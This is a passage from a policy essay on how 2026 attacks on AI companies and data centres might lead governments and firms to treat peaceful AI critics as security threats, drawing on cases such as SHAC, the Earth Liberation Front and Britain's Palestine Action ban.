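In June 2026 members of Congress began describing opposition to data centres as a national security problem, citing foreign influence rather than violence. On 4 June Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter asking the Trump administration to investigate. Committee Republicans said there was "strong evidence" that China-linked campaigns were behind at least part of the local opposition (Portuondo, 2026, *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*). The letter went to FBI director Kash Patel and two of the president's technology advisers, and asked for a briefing by 18 June (Gizmodo, 2026, *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*).

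Other Republicans made similar requests over the next six months. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department on 10 June (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). By late July a group of lawmakers had urged the acting attorney general to investigate organisations with alleged ties to China and Russia (Mizell, 2026, *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers*). In September Jason Smith and John Moolenaar turned to the tax authorities, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party was exploiting tax-exempt nonprofits (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). In early December Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against a $5 billion data centre in Maryland (Zimmermann, 2026, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*).

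The public evidence for the claim is mixed at best. The June letter reportedly drew on a report by Power The Future, an advocacy group that supports data centre construction. The group's description of its findings mostly concerns national environmental organisations, billionaire donors and professional activists who pretend that their campaigns are local, all of which could legally happen without help from Beijing. One supporter of the claim told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it was credible because OpenAI had published information about people linked to Chinese influence operations who used its models. Such operations may well exist, but a foreign government can post about an American dispute without having started it. The lawmakers would need to show that the opposition would be noticeably smaller without the foreign effort.

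There are good reasons to doubt that foreign influence is behind the opposition to data centres. Republicans lead 55 percent of that opposition, according to the headline of Collins (2026), in *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop*. Even Cotton's office granted that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs and natural resources. People can notice that their electricity bills are rising without foreign prompting.

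These requests combine two possible responses to an attack: protecting the industry as a national asset and treating its critics as a danger. TechNet, a technology trade association, welcomed the first. Local politics is a more likely trigger for the requests than the firebombing eight weeks earlier. Two days after the June letter, *Lawmakers Warn China May Be Fueling US Data Center Backlash* (Eastman, 2026) listed recent defeats for the industry: Seattle had blocked new data centres for a year, voters in a California city had banned them, and a project in Utah was shrinking under public pressure. Lawmakers who wanted those projects built had good reason to look for an outside culprit, and China was already a familiar rival.

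The attacks may still have helped, because a claim that foreigners are stirring up opposition sounds more alarming when someone has recently tried to burn a house down. A future attack by a person with any Chinese connection would add to the alarm. But the FBI and the Justice Department decide whether to investigate. Legislators can only ask them to, and Fallon was still asking in December.

### What legislators, voters and the president did

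Opponents of data centres kept winning in ordinary politics after April, which should have been harder if people had come to see AI's critics as a security threat. Besides the local bans, fourteen states were considering moratoria on data centre construction by late June, according to Abrams, and New York had announced one by July, The National reported. These campaigners worked through councils, legislatures and a ballot while lawmakers were asking the FBI to investigate the opposition.

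The success of campaigns against data centres counts against the strongest form of the prediction, that an attack quickly moves decisions out of public view. It is weaker evidence against the narrower forms, since a fusion center can still open a file where a city council has refused a building permit. The campaigners might also have won more without the attacks, and only a comparison of similar places before and after April could show that. Most people who object to a data centre worry about water, noise and electricity, so their success is little evidence of how officials will treat the smaller group who warn of human extinction, a fear shared by the man who allegedly attacked Altman's home. The Indianapolis case belongs with the neighbourhood disputes, since the gunman left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

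Guthrie doubted that Congress needed new laws on data centres, but he also joined House leaders in saying that it "must take action" after Trump asked for legislation to keep the cost of data centres' electricity off other customers' bills, according to E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home*. Although he suspected a Chinese campaign, he was also responding to the complaint behind it. Members of both parties in the House introduced a bill to regulate AI.

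In May Trump backed out of signing an executive order on the most advanced models. It would have set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before wider release, to protect critical infrastructure from hacking. By 22 June, however, Abrams could cite a recent executive order as part of a turn toward regulation. That turn suggests the White House did not respond to the attacks by shielding developers from every demand.

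The abandoned order also shows that a government can treat AI as a security matter for reasons unrelated to violence. Early access to models would have been a security measure, and its stated purpose concerned the harm AI systems can do to computer networks. That danger became more visible later in the year, when hasty repairs to software flaws that AI had found reportedly caused outages in aviation and banking (Boguslaw, 2026, *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*). By then industry groups had spent months asking for AI to receive the critical infrastructure status that dams and nuclear plants have. The April attacks are therefore unlikely to explain every new security measure of 2026, because the threat of hacking gave officials a separate reason to act.

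Polls, like the moratoria, suggest that the public distrusts the AI industry. Abrams cites a January 2026 poll in which voters thought, by two to one, that the Trump administration was too close to big technology companies. In results that Anthropic released in June, only 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Neither poll asked the same question before and after April, so they cannot show whether the attacks changed public opinion. But if the attacks did create sympathy for the industry, few people were willing to trust it even so. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, one of the lowest figures in the world. An official asking for emergency powers to protect AI companies would therefore struggle to win public support.

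### Monitoring and its critics

Officials have a serious case for some monitoring. In January 2026 Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin, cutting electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, in a protest partly aimed at AI's use of power. Two months earlier, anarchists had set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in Meudon, near Paris. Attackers also killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and wounded the head of a nuclear engineering group in Italy in 2012. Police would be failing at their job if they waited for an attack before looking for attackers. When Gizmodo asked the FBI about the leaked reports, the bureau said it investigates people who commit or intend violence and crimes that break federal law or threaten national security.

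The Philadelphia analysts' warning of violence over data centres proved loosely correct. Four months later, someone fired 13 rounds at a councilman's house because of a data centre. But the analysts had warned of attacks on facilities around Philadelphia, and the gunman targeted a family home in Indianapolis. A collection of memes probably would not have helped anyone stop him.

The main academic critics accept most of the case for security. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, wants governments and companies to protect likely targets, share intelligence and break up terrorist networks. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, wants intelligence agencies to look for signs of violent intent. Both object that officials are also scrutinizing people who show no such signs. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer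 in Philadelphia, made a similar complaint about the December alert, telling Sledge and Biddle that the concerns in it were legitimate and popular.

In both of his 2026 articles, Lubrano warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security problem because of the violence. Many extremists already believe that technology serves surveillance and control. If police respond to an attack by watching peaceful critics, he argues, they will seem to confirm that belief and may push more aggrieved people toward violence. He thinks companies and governments should talk to critics and regulate technology better. He also rejects the American strategy's focus on the left. Far-right extremists attack technology too. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 36 percent of terrorist attacks in Europe in 2025, according to the Europol figures he cites, but most such attacks damage property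 and few hurt anyone.

If Lubrano is right, the five-step argument leaves out a loop in which attacks lead to crackdowns, which lead to more attacks. The mechanism is plausible, but he offers little evidence of how strong it is. He acknowledges that nobody has built a comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and without one, researchers can't easily test whether such attacks become more common after a crackdown. His warning concerns only how states treat critics, not absorption or racing.

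The label is less objectionable than some of its uses. Lubrano uses a similar term, "anti-technology extremism", and complains that researchers have lacked such a category. They have often classified Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" who spent 17 years bombing scientists and executives, under environmentalism. But Lubrano reserves his term for people who see technology as a single system threatening humanity and want to eradicate it. That definition excludes a resident at a budget meeting. It may even exclude the man accused of attacking Altman, since Lubrano treats the case as that of an individual with no ties to a particular ideology or network.

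The New York analysts defined the threat much less carefully. WIRED quotes them warning about "paranoid views regarding AI", including the belief that people should devote themselves to ensuring that a godlike AI complies with human morality. Apart from the word "godlike", this fairly describes the work of many AI safety researchers, including some at OpenAI. An analyst who took the description literally would have to open files on staff at the company the label is supposed to protect.

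The firebombing also suggests which kind of monitoring would have worked. The suspect lived in Texas, posted in an online forum and reportedly spoke on a podcast about attacking chief executives. Police attending town halls in Pennsylvania would not have come across him, but a search for people proposing to kill executives might have found him, which supports Abrams's advice. Even that search would produce many false alarms, because many people joke about Mangione and very few of them prepare an attack.

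Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, is more concerned with why people turn to violence. He argues that AI creates an "accountability gap". When an automated system costs someone a job or a benefit, no one seems to have made the decision, and people can direct their anger at a visible executive or building. At a panel in Washington in July, he said that technology executives too often treat regulation as a concession to extremists, The National reported. He defended New York's moratorium because the state would publish studies of water use and environmental effects during the pause, which would narrow the accountability gap.

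His complaint suggests how violence could make AI more dangerous without securitization. Legislators who share the executives' view might drop a sensible rule after an attack to avoid appearing to reward the attacker. New York announced its moratorium about three months after the firebombing, so its officials, at least, were not deterred.

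## Crackdowns on advocacy after militant campaigns

Police can arrest an arsonist without acting against everyone who shares the arsonist's opinions, so attacks on AI companies would hurt peaceful campaigners only if the response spread from a few offenders to a much larger group. Earlier militant campaigns, meaning sustained efforts by private individuals to stop an activity through sabotage, threats or violence, show how this can happen.

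Legislators may write a new offence that covers more than the attackers did. Prosecutors may charge organisers with conspiracy, which can send someone who ran a website to prison as well as the people who broke windows. Sentencing rules for terrorism can lengthen a sentence from a few years to a few decades. Police may send informants into meetings, where they will also watch law-abiding members, and officials may press banks, donors and web hosts to drop a group. Some people who have broken no law will then stop campaigning because they can't tell what is still allowed.

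### The Huntingdon campaign in Britain

Huntingdon Life Sciences tested drugs and chemicals on animals. In the 1990s, television footage showed workers abusing animals at its British laboratory, and in 1999 activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close the company down. They put much of their pressure on Huntingdon's suppliers, customers, banks and shareholders, who had little reason to put up with trouble on its behalf. Many supporters only held placards and wrote letters, but others sent threats, planted hoax bombs, vandalised homes and burned cars. In 2001 masked men beat the company's managing director with pickaxe handles outside his house.

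In 2003 Huntingdon won a British court injunction that kept protesters, peaceful as well as violent, away from its sites and its employees' homes. In 2004 police chiefs set up the National Extremism Tactical Coordination Unit to advise police forces and the companies under attack. The government also helped Huntingdon with banking and insurance when commercial firms withdrew.

The Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 then created two offences that protected only animal research. One made it a crime to intimidate people connected to an animal research organisation. The other covered anyone who committed a crime or a civil wrong to try to make a supplier or customer break off a contract with such an organisation. Each carried up to five years in prison. Including civil wrongs widened the criminal law. Trespass in England is normally a matter for a private lawsuit, but a trespasser who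 wanted a supplier to drop a laboratory could now be imprisoned.

But prosecutors obtained the longest sentences under a much older law, without needing the 2005 offences. In January 2009 a judge in Winchester sentenced seven SHAC organisers and supporters to between four and eleven years each, 50 years in total, for conspiracy to blackmail.

Prosecutors used the new law against people at the edge of the movement. In 2008 a court sentenced Sean Kirtley, who had helped run a campaign against a different laboratory, to four and a half years under the 2005 Act. Much of the case concerned his work on a website that publicised demonstrations. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction the following year, after he had spent about 16 months in prison.

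The police unit continued after the attacks on laboratories that had justified it declined, and police who monitored "domestic extremism" gave more attention to other protesters, including climate campaigners. They also kept records on John Catt, a pensioner with no criminal record who sketched at demonstrations against an arms factory in Brighton. In 2019, when Catt was 94, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated his right to privacy by keeping the records.

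SHAC closed in 2014 and blamed state repression. Groups that lobbied against animal testing by ordinary means did much better. In 2013 the European Union completed a ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals, which these groups had sought for decades. SHAC may have hastened or delayed the ban, but the crackdown did not end the lobbying groups' influence, even though they were working for the same cause in the same years.

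### The Huntingdon prosecutions in the United States

American supporters formed their own branch of SHAC, and federal prosecutors charged it under the *Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992*, which Congress had passed to stop people from physically disrupting farms and laboratories. On 2 March 2006 a jury in New Jersey convicted the organisation and six of its organisers. *Third is First of Circuits to Address Constitutionality of AEPA* (2009) lists the group's president, campaign coordinator and website manager among them.

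Prosecutors presented no evidence that any of the six took part directly in vandalism or violence, according to the Digital Media Law Project. They relied on web posts and video in which members celebrated such acts and claimed credit for them as "we". The judge sentenced the six to between one and six years in prison. Peter Goldberger, a defence lawyer, complained that the government was "always doing the same thing, prosecuting the loud leaders" for crimes they had neither committed nor planned (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. appeals court upholds convictions of animal-rights activists charged under terrorism statute*, 2009).

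The defendants appealed on free speech grounds. In *United States of America v. Darius Fullmer*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the convictions in October 2009. The judges accepted that much of what SHAC published was protected speech. But its website had also told supporters when and how to flood companies' computers with traffic, and some defendants had invoked earlier attacks to frighten new targets. The panel was split (Hilden, 2009, *A First Amendment Challenge to Animal Activists' Convictions*). Paul Hetznecker represented one of the six defendants, Andrew Stepanian, according to a case summary on animallaw.info. Twenty years after the trial, Hetznecker criticised the Philadelphia police alert about opponents of data centres.

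Less than nine months after the verdict, George W. Bush signed the *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006). Prosecutors had just shown that the old law could put SHAC's leaders in prison, so Congress can't have needed a new one for that. Synder, in a student research journal at the University of Oregon, noted that the new Act also protected businesses and people who merely dealt with an animal enterprise, and that its penalties mostly depended on how much economic damage an offender caused. The security news site OODA Loop said the Act covered threats and harassment that frightened staff without physically disrupting anything, such as posting employees' home telephone numbers online.

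The Act exempts peaceful picketing and other protected expression, and prosecutors have rarely used it, but its critics expected it to silence ordinary protest. The CLDC's *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (AETA)*, a page by lawyers who defend activists, describes it as a law that corporations designed to protect their profits, and says Bush signed it at the urging of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of state legislators and companies.

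Courts limited the Act further. In California, prosecutors charged four activists, including Joseph Buddenberg, over protests at the homes of university researchers. A judge rejected their constitutional challenge in October 2009, according to Georgetown Law, but dismissed the indictment the next year because prosecutors had not specified what the four had done. In *Blum v. Holder*, five activists sued, saying that fear of the Act had stopped them from protesting lawfully. A federal appeals court rejected their suit in 2014, reasoning that they had no good reason to fear the Act because it did not cover what they wanted to do.

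The five plaintiffs' fear may have been real despite the ruling in *Blum*. An activist who hears that people who ran a website went to prison, and that the law now has "terrorism" in its title, may well stay home without reading the exemptions. It took more than seven years for a court to tell the plaintiffs that they could protest.

Mainstream groups mostly avoided prosecution. Hilden, who was a member of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), noted in her first FindLaw column on the case that PETA had also investigated cruelty at Huntingdon. PETA had publicised the same abuses as SHAC, but prosecutors did not put it on trial with them. The main kind of evidence that worked against SHAC in the New Jersey trial was its leaders' public celebration of illegal acts. PauseAI condemned the firebombing of Altman's home, so a prosecutor who wanted to bring a similar case against it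 would lack that evidence.

### The Earth Liberation Front

Small groups of American environmentalists using the name Earth Liberation Front burned ski lodges, car dealerships, timber company offices and research buildings, mostly from the mid-1990s on. The arsonists killed nobody, but in 2005 John Lewis, a senior FBI official, told a Senate committee that environmental and animal rights extremists were one of the most serious domestic terrorism threats. The FBI blamed these extremists for more than 1,200 crimes and about $110 million in damage.

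In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people to between about three and thirteen years for a series of these arsons. Prosecutors asked for a terrorism enhancement, and she applied it to some of the ten. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the enhancement raises the offence level by twelve, to at least 32, and puts even a first offender in the worst category of criminal record. For a first offender at level 20, it raises the recommended sentence from 33 to 41 months to 210 to 262 months, or up to almost 22 years. Judges can go below the guidelines, and the Oregon sentences were much shorter than the harshest reading of them allowed.

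This rule could matter for the man accused of attacking Altman's home. The federal explosives charge against him is a type that can qualify, but prosecutors would also have to show that he meant to influence or retaliate against the government, and he allegedly attacked a private company and its chief executive. The guidelines also let a judge give a longer sentence for an attempt to intimidate civilians, but that increase is not automatic. The domestic terrorism label that Missakian conditionally raised could therefore mean many years in prison.

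The FBI also relied on informants. One, a young woman who called herself Anna, travelled with Eric McDavid and two friends while they discussed bombing targets in California. She gave them money, a car and a cabin that the FBI had bugged. McDavid was sentenced to almost 20 years in prison in 2008, although the group had not carried out a bombing. In 2015 a judge released him after prosecutors admitted that the government had withheld documents that could have helped his defence.

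There is direct evidence that investigators overreached in investigating lawful groups. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general reviewed FBI investigations of PETA, Greenpeace and several peace groups from the years after September 2001. He found that some investigations had weak factual grounds or went on too long, and that the FBI had classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as "acts of terrorism". As a result, some activists were placed on a terrorist watch list. He did not find that agents had chosen these groups simply because of their views.

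All this hurt individuals badly, but it is hard to detect much harm to the larger environmental movement. The big American environmental organisations kept their offices, donors and lobbyists while the FBI was calling arson by environmentalists a leading terrorist threat. That fits the view that mainstream climate activism survived its radicals. But it is weak evidence about small groups, including most of those that campaign about AI extinction risk, because small groups have less money for lawyers and are more likely to know someone on a list.

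### The memorandum after Charlie Kirk's killing

Governments sometimes crack down after a single attack. On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university in Utah. Prosecutors charged one man. Within about two weeks of the killing, President Trump signed an order labelling antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation, and then National Security Presidential Memorandum 7, which was aimed at organisations and their donors.

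In the memorandum, Trump told the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate people and groups that fund, organise or encourage political violence. He told the Treasury to trace their money and the tax authorities to make sure no tax-exempt organisation was financing them. He also listed themes that supposedly connect such violence, including anti-capitalism, hostility to Christianity and extremism on migration, race and gender, though millions of peaceful people hold such views.

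The memorandum created no new crime, and American law has no procedure for banning a domestic group as terrorist, but prosecutors already had strong laws. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Antifa Cell Members in North Texas Sentenced to 100 Years* (2026) reports that eight people received sentences totalling 450 years in June 2026 over an attack on an immigration detention centre in Texas. Benjamin Song, whom a jury had convicted of trying to murder a police officer, received 100 years. Daniel Sanchez-Estrada received 30 years, although prosecutors accused him of concealing documents, not of joining the attack. In the same announcement, FBI director Kash Patel promised to dismantle antifa "and its funding networks across the country".

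The Texas attack happened on 4 July 2025, more than two months before Kirk's death, so the memorandum did not cause the arrests. It may have affected how prosecutors presented the case. The department called these the first sentences for antifa defendants since Trump's order, and Ryan Raybould, the U.S. attorney in the case, said his office would also pursue people who fund such groups.

This precedent gives the strongest support to the warning about AI. After one murder, the government went after organisations with no known part in it. But the administration had been hostile to these opponents for years, and the killing mostly gave it an occasion to act. Its relations with AI's critics are more complicated, since some of them are conservatives and many object to data centres in Republican districts. In September 2026, lawmakers asked the tax authorities to look into nonprofits that oppose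 data centres. They used the same channel as the memorandum, but cited Chinese influence as the reason.

Public reaction did limit the pressure in one well-known case. A week after the killing, ABC suspended the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over remarks about it, following a threat from the chairman of the federal broadcasting regulator. Viewers cancelled subscriptions, some Republican senators objected to the threat, and Kimmel was back on air within a week. A small nonprofit that loses its bank account can't expect a similar public response.

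### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

British law gives the government broader powers here than American law does. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the home secretary may ban an organisation involved in terrorism, which the Act defines to include serious damage to property for a political cause, even if nobody is hurt. After a ban, inviting support for the group or displaying its name approvingly is a terrorist offence.

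Palestine Action spent five years breaking into and damaging sites that its members linked to Israel's military, mostly those of defence companies. In 2025 some members entered the air base at Brize Norton and damaged two planes. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, banned the group that July. The House of Commons approved the ban by a large majority, but the same vote also banned two violent far-right groups, so MPs could not vote on Palestine Action separately.

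Lawyers for Huda Ammori, a co-founder of Palestine Action, told the Supreme Court that officials had assessed only three of the group's 385 actions as meeting the definition of terrorism, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even without intent to endanger life. *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court* (Tobin, 2026) reported that the Home Office's case rested heavily on a 2024 raid on the Israeli defence company Elbit Systems.

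Police arrested more than 3,600 people in connection with support for the group between the ban and June 2026. That was more than a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since September 2001. In November, Tobin put the total at more than 4,000. Most of those arrested were at protests, and many were holding a sign. The ban also means the novelist Sally Rooney's books can no longer be sold in Britain, because she planned to give royalties to the group.

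In February 2026 three High Court judges ruled that the ban on Palestine Action was unlawful, but on 15 June five Court of Appeal judges reversed them (ABC News, *UK's ban on Palestine Action was lawful, Court of Appeal says*, 2026). Sue Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, wrote that it was not a "sustainable proposition" to call the group nonviolent, and the judges thought the government had struck a fair balance with freedom of expression (Xinhua, *Britain court upholds ban on Palestine Action as terrorist group*). The reversal allowed more than 700 prosecutions of supporters to go ahead (The Jewish Chronicle, *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead*, 2026). Green (2026), in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, argued that ministers now have broad powers under a law that was already broad. The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal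 on 4 and 5 November and reserved its judgment.

A lawyer for the Community Security Trust, which protects British Jews, defended the ban before the Supreme Court, saying that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses and that lifting the ban could encourage antisemitic violence. Pro-Palestinian Jewish organisations disputed that the banned group had targeted Jews.

The ban's success against the wider movement is less clear. Support for the group continued, with the ban having "failed to quell support" according to Al-Monitor's *Fight over pro-Palestinian group ban heads to UK's highest court* (2026), and over 300 people risked arrest at a single protest in London days before the hearing. The ban gave peaceful supporters a new reason to protest, which was to defend their own freedom to speak, and made it very easy to break the law in doing so. But turnout doesn't show how many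 people the ban deterred, and someone with a visa, a security clearance or a teaching job has far more to lose from a terrorism arrest than a retired person does.

A British group that sabotaged AI companies would face the same law. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, which would help ministers argue that damage to one was serious. But the government banned Palestine Action only after the group had claimed hundreds of actions over five years. The home secretary could not ban a lone firebomber, because the law only allows bans on organisations.

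### Comparative studies

These cases are famous partly because the state reacted strongly, so they are a biased sample. Studies that compare many places give a better idea of how common such reactions are.

In *Does Terrorism Threaten Human Rights?* (2010), Axel Dreher, Martin Gassebner and Lars-H. R. Siemers tested whether governments in 111 countries respected human rights less when they faced more terrorism, using several measures of both from 1973 to 2002. Terrorism significantly reduced respect for "basic human rights", which include freedom from torture, political imprisonment and killing by the state, and reduced civil rights to some extent. They found no effect on "empowerment rights", such as freedom of speech and the right to take part in politics.

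The last result counts against the prediction of a general attack on advocacy. If terrorism usually led governments to restrict speech, the data should have shown it. But political imprisonment did increase, and governments can frighten many campaigners by jailing a few. The data are also coarse, and a country's yearly free speech score would not change because a police unit opened files on a few hundred people. Most of the terrorism in the sample was also far deadlier than a burnt gate.

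*Legislative response to international terrorism* (Epifanio, 2011) records the counterterrorism measures that 20 Western democracies adopted in the years after the attacks of September 2001. Britain and the United States adopted many restrictions, while some others adopted few, although all of them had seen the same attacks and most belonged to the same alliances. Governments therefore have a lot of choice in how they respond to an attack. This is mildly bad news for AI, because the two countries that legislated heavily are also home to many of the leading AI companies and many of the people campaigning against them.

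Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examines whether voters turn against a movement, which neither of the other studies does. It covers Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. After protesters used violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about crime and disorder and less about civil rights.

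Wasow used rainfall to test whether rioting caused changes in how people voted. Many riots broke out in April 1968 after the murder of Martin Luther King, but people riot less in the rain. Because rainfall doesn't depend on how a county plans to vote, he could compare rainy places with dry ones. He estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency that year.

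That is strong evidence that violence can damage a cause through elections, even without a crackdown first. The method assumes that rain in April affected votes in November only through its effect on violence. By contrast, Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that support for spending on public schools rose among both Black and white voters in Los Angeles after the 1992 riot. The 1968 riots also involved many thousands of people in over a hundred cities, while the attacks on AI companies have involved a handful of people, and few voters could connect those attacks with a party.

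Experiments suggest that militants may sometimes help moderates. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had about 2,800 Americans read about invented animal rights and climate groups. People supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used tactics such as property destruction, because the moderates looked reasonable in comparison. But the participants could easily tell the groups apart, and critics who link PauseAI to Moreno-Gama through his forum posts are trying to blur that distinction.

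### A model bill that covers data centres

ALEC's members write model laws for state legislators to copy, and the CLDC credits the group with promoting the animal enterprise law. ALEC now has a draft bill, the *Critical Infrastructure Security Act*, that would protect data centres. A member submitted it for discussion in 2026. Task force members vote on such drafts, and ALEC removes those that fail.

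The draft lists data centres alongside power stations, hospitals and dams. Entering a restricted area without permission would be a misdemeanour, or a felony if the person meant to steal, cause damage or spy on security measures. Damaging infrastructure would always be a felony, and the definition of damage includes defacing it, with no minimum cost. A protester who sprayed a slogan on a data centre's wall could commit the same basic offence as one who smashed its generators, although sabotage and serious losses would carry heavier penalties.

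If prosecutors proved terrorist intent, which includes trying to influence government policy by intimidation or coercion, the state's terrorism penalties would apply, or five to twenty years in prison in states that have none. Most worryingly for campaign groups, the bill would also make an organisation liable if a senior manager "recklessly tolerated" a crime. A prosecutor might cite Moreno-Gama's "ambiguous" message in PauseAI's forum, for example, but would still need to connect the group's managers to an offence against infrastructure, and the gate of a private house is not infrastructure. Even so, a cautious lawyer would tell the group to moderate more strictly or close the forum.

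Under the draft, protest and civil disobedience would not by themselves prove terrorist intent, and someone who provides legal, medical or financial services without knowing of a planned crime would not be liable. This should make it harder to use the bill against banks and web hosts. The summary also mentions exceptions for protest and journalism, but the operative text has no general exception for either. The draft looks unfinished, since one clause refers to a Section 14 and the text ends at Section 12. States that adopt it may add the missing parts or overlook them.

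There is little sign that attacks on AI developers inspired the bill. Its findings concern energy, water and other services, and do not mention AI companies or the firebombing. ALEC was already promoting infrastructure bills after the mostly peaceful protests against the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2016 and 2017, and many states adopted similar laws. Those laws show that legislators can restrict protest without a violent campaign to justify it. The bill's supporters had a reason to want it without any attack on AI developers, though an attack on a data centre would probably help such a bill pass.

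### Company monitoring of activists

Companies can monitor their critics without any new law. In *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*, published on 9 September 2026, Boguslaw (2026) used job advertisements and a podcast to report on the security staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In an August advertisement, Anthropic sought an intelligence specialist to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" global threats, listing activism among them, between crime and attacks on the AI sector by foreign states.

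On the podcast, Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations centre, said that Samdesk, a risk detection company, had warned his team that organisers had moved a protest forward. The team had about an hour to send an executive out by another route. A colleague said the goal was to move from reacting to threats toward predicting and preventing them. Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach.

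Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. In July, it had told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to the police.

This evidence does not fully support the headline. Steering an executive around a demonstration is ordinary security work, and a company can learn of a public protest without spying on anyone. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026) went further, describing the system as aimed at tracking activists. Neither article identifies a peaceful activist on whom Anthropic kept a file. The job advertisement is still troubling, because an analyst who follows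 it literally will treat activism as a threat to investigate, as the police analysts in Philadelphia did.

Anthropic has good reason to worry about violence. On 15 April, five days after the firebombing, a man followed an employee into the company's lobby, carrying an envelope marked with a senior executive's name. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*. The encounter ended without violence.

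The known reports to police concern threats, not activism. In one case, Anthropic told San Francisco police that a user had written to Claude about buying a rifle and having Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The company cited internal policy and would not show officers the messages, so they could not judge for themselves how serious he was. The user later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another case, in which a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The charge does not depend on her opinion of AI.

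Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has some sympathy for the companies, because they could be liable if they ignored a threat and someone then carried it out. He also expects them to report too many people as public hostility grows. Companies have a reason to over-report, because a false report does them little harm, while someone could die if they fail to report a real threat. Each new attack strengthens that incentive, even without any action by politicians.

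Ellison gave the interview in 2025 and was describing an earlier protest, so Anthropic was monitoring demonstrations before the April attacks, including the firebombing of Altman's home. The attacks therefore can't explain why the monitoring began, though they may have led Anthropic to expand it. Boguslaw also fears that official status as critical infrastructure would give AI companies more federal intelligence and more say over whom agencies regard as a threat. One of the groups asking for that status is Americans for Responsible Innovation. Boguslaw calls it a booster of AI, but it usually campaigns for stricter rules on the technology. People who want AI companies regulated may therefore help bring those companies closer to the police.

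## State protection of developers, and when it becomes control

A state can guard an AI company without running it, by posting officers outside its buildings and prosecuting attackers. It can also support the company with banking, insurance or special legal powers. It controls the company when officials decide what it builds, whom it employs or who may buy its products. Only control counts as absorption and would put officials in charge of how a developer trains its models. People who warn that attacks would lead governments to take over AI companies often treat protection and takeover as a single process.

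A government that guards and supports AI developers could still end up controlling them. Officers who protect a laboratory will want to know who works there and what is inside. A government that insures a developer may want a say in how it handles risk, as insurers usually do. A company that can't operate without the state's help will also find it hard to refuse officials' requests. These are reasonable guesses, and two earlier campaigns against companies offer a way to check them.

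### Huntingdon's account at the Bank of England

The British government went unusually far to keep Huntingdon Life Sciences in business during the campaign against its animal testing. By early 2001 the company faced receivership unless its lenders delayed repayment of a £22.6 million loan, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntingdon faces receivership as protesters target financial backers* (2001), and protests had forced it to postpone talks with American investors. Both the company and the government claimed that its failure could threaten the whole British pharmaceuticals industry.

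Hansard (2001), the official record of Parliament, shows that as part of Huntingdon's new funding deal, the Department of Trade and Industry agreed to provide basic banking if nobody else would. By July no one else was willing, because activists had intimidated bank staff, so the department let Huntingdon use one of the department's own accounts at the Bank of England, which normally serves only the government and the financial sector. The Independent's *Bank of England agrees to bail out animal testing company* called the move unprecedented and reported that the account would handle more than £100 million in receipts and payments a year.

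"Bail out" was an exaggeration. Patricia Hewitt, the trade secretary, told MPs that her department was giving Huntingdon no overdraft or other financial support and would recover its direct costs from the company. She also said that the government did not intend to become a "supplier of last resort" for firms in temporary difficulty (Hansard, 2001). Ruth Kelly, a Treasury minister, added that Huntingdon was not a customer of the Bank of England, because the account belonged to the department (Hansard, 2001). The government mostly helped by shielding Huntingdon's banking from intimidation, since activists could frighten a bank clerk but had little hope of pressuring the Bank into closing a ministry's account.

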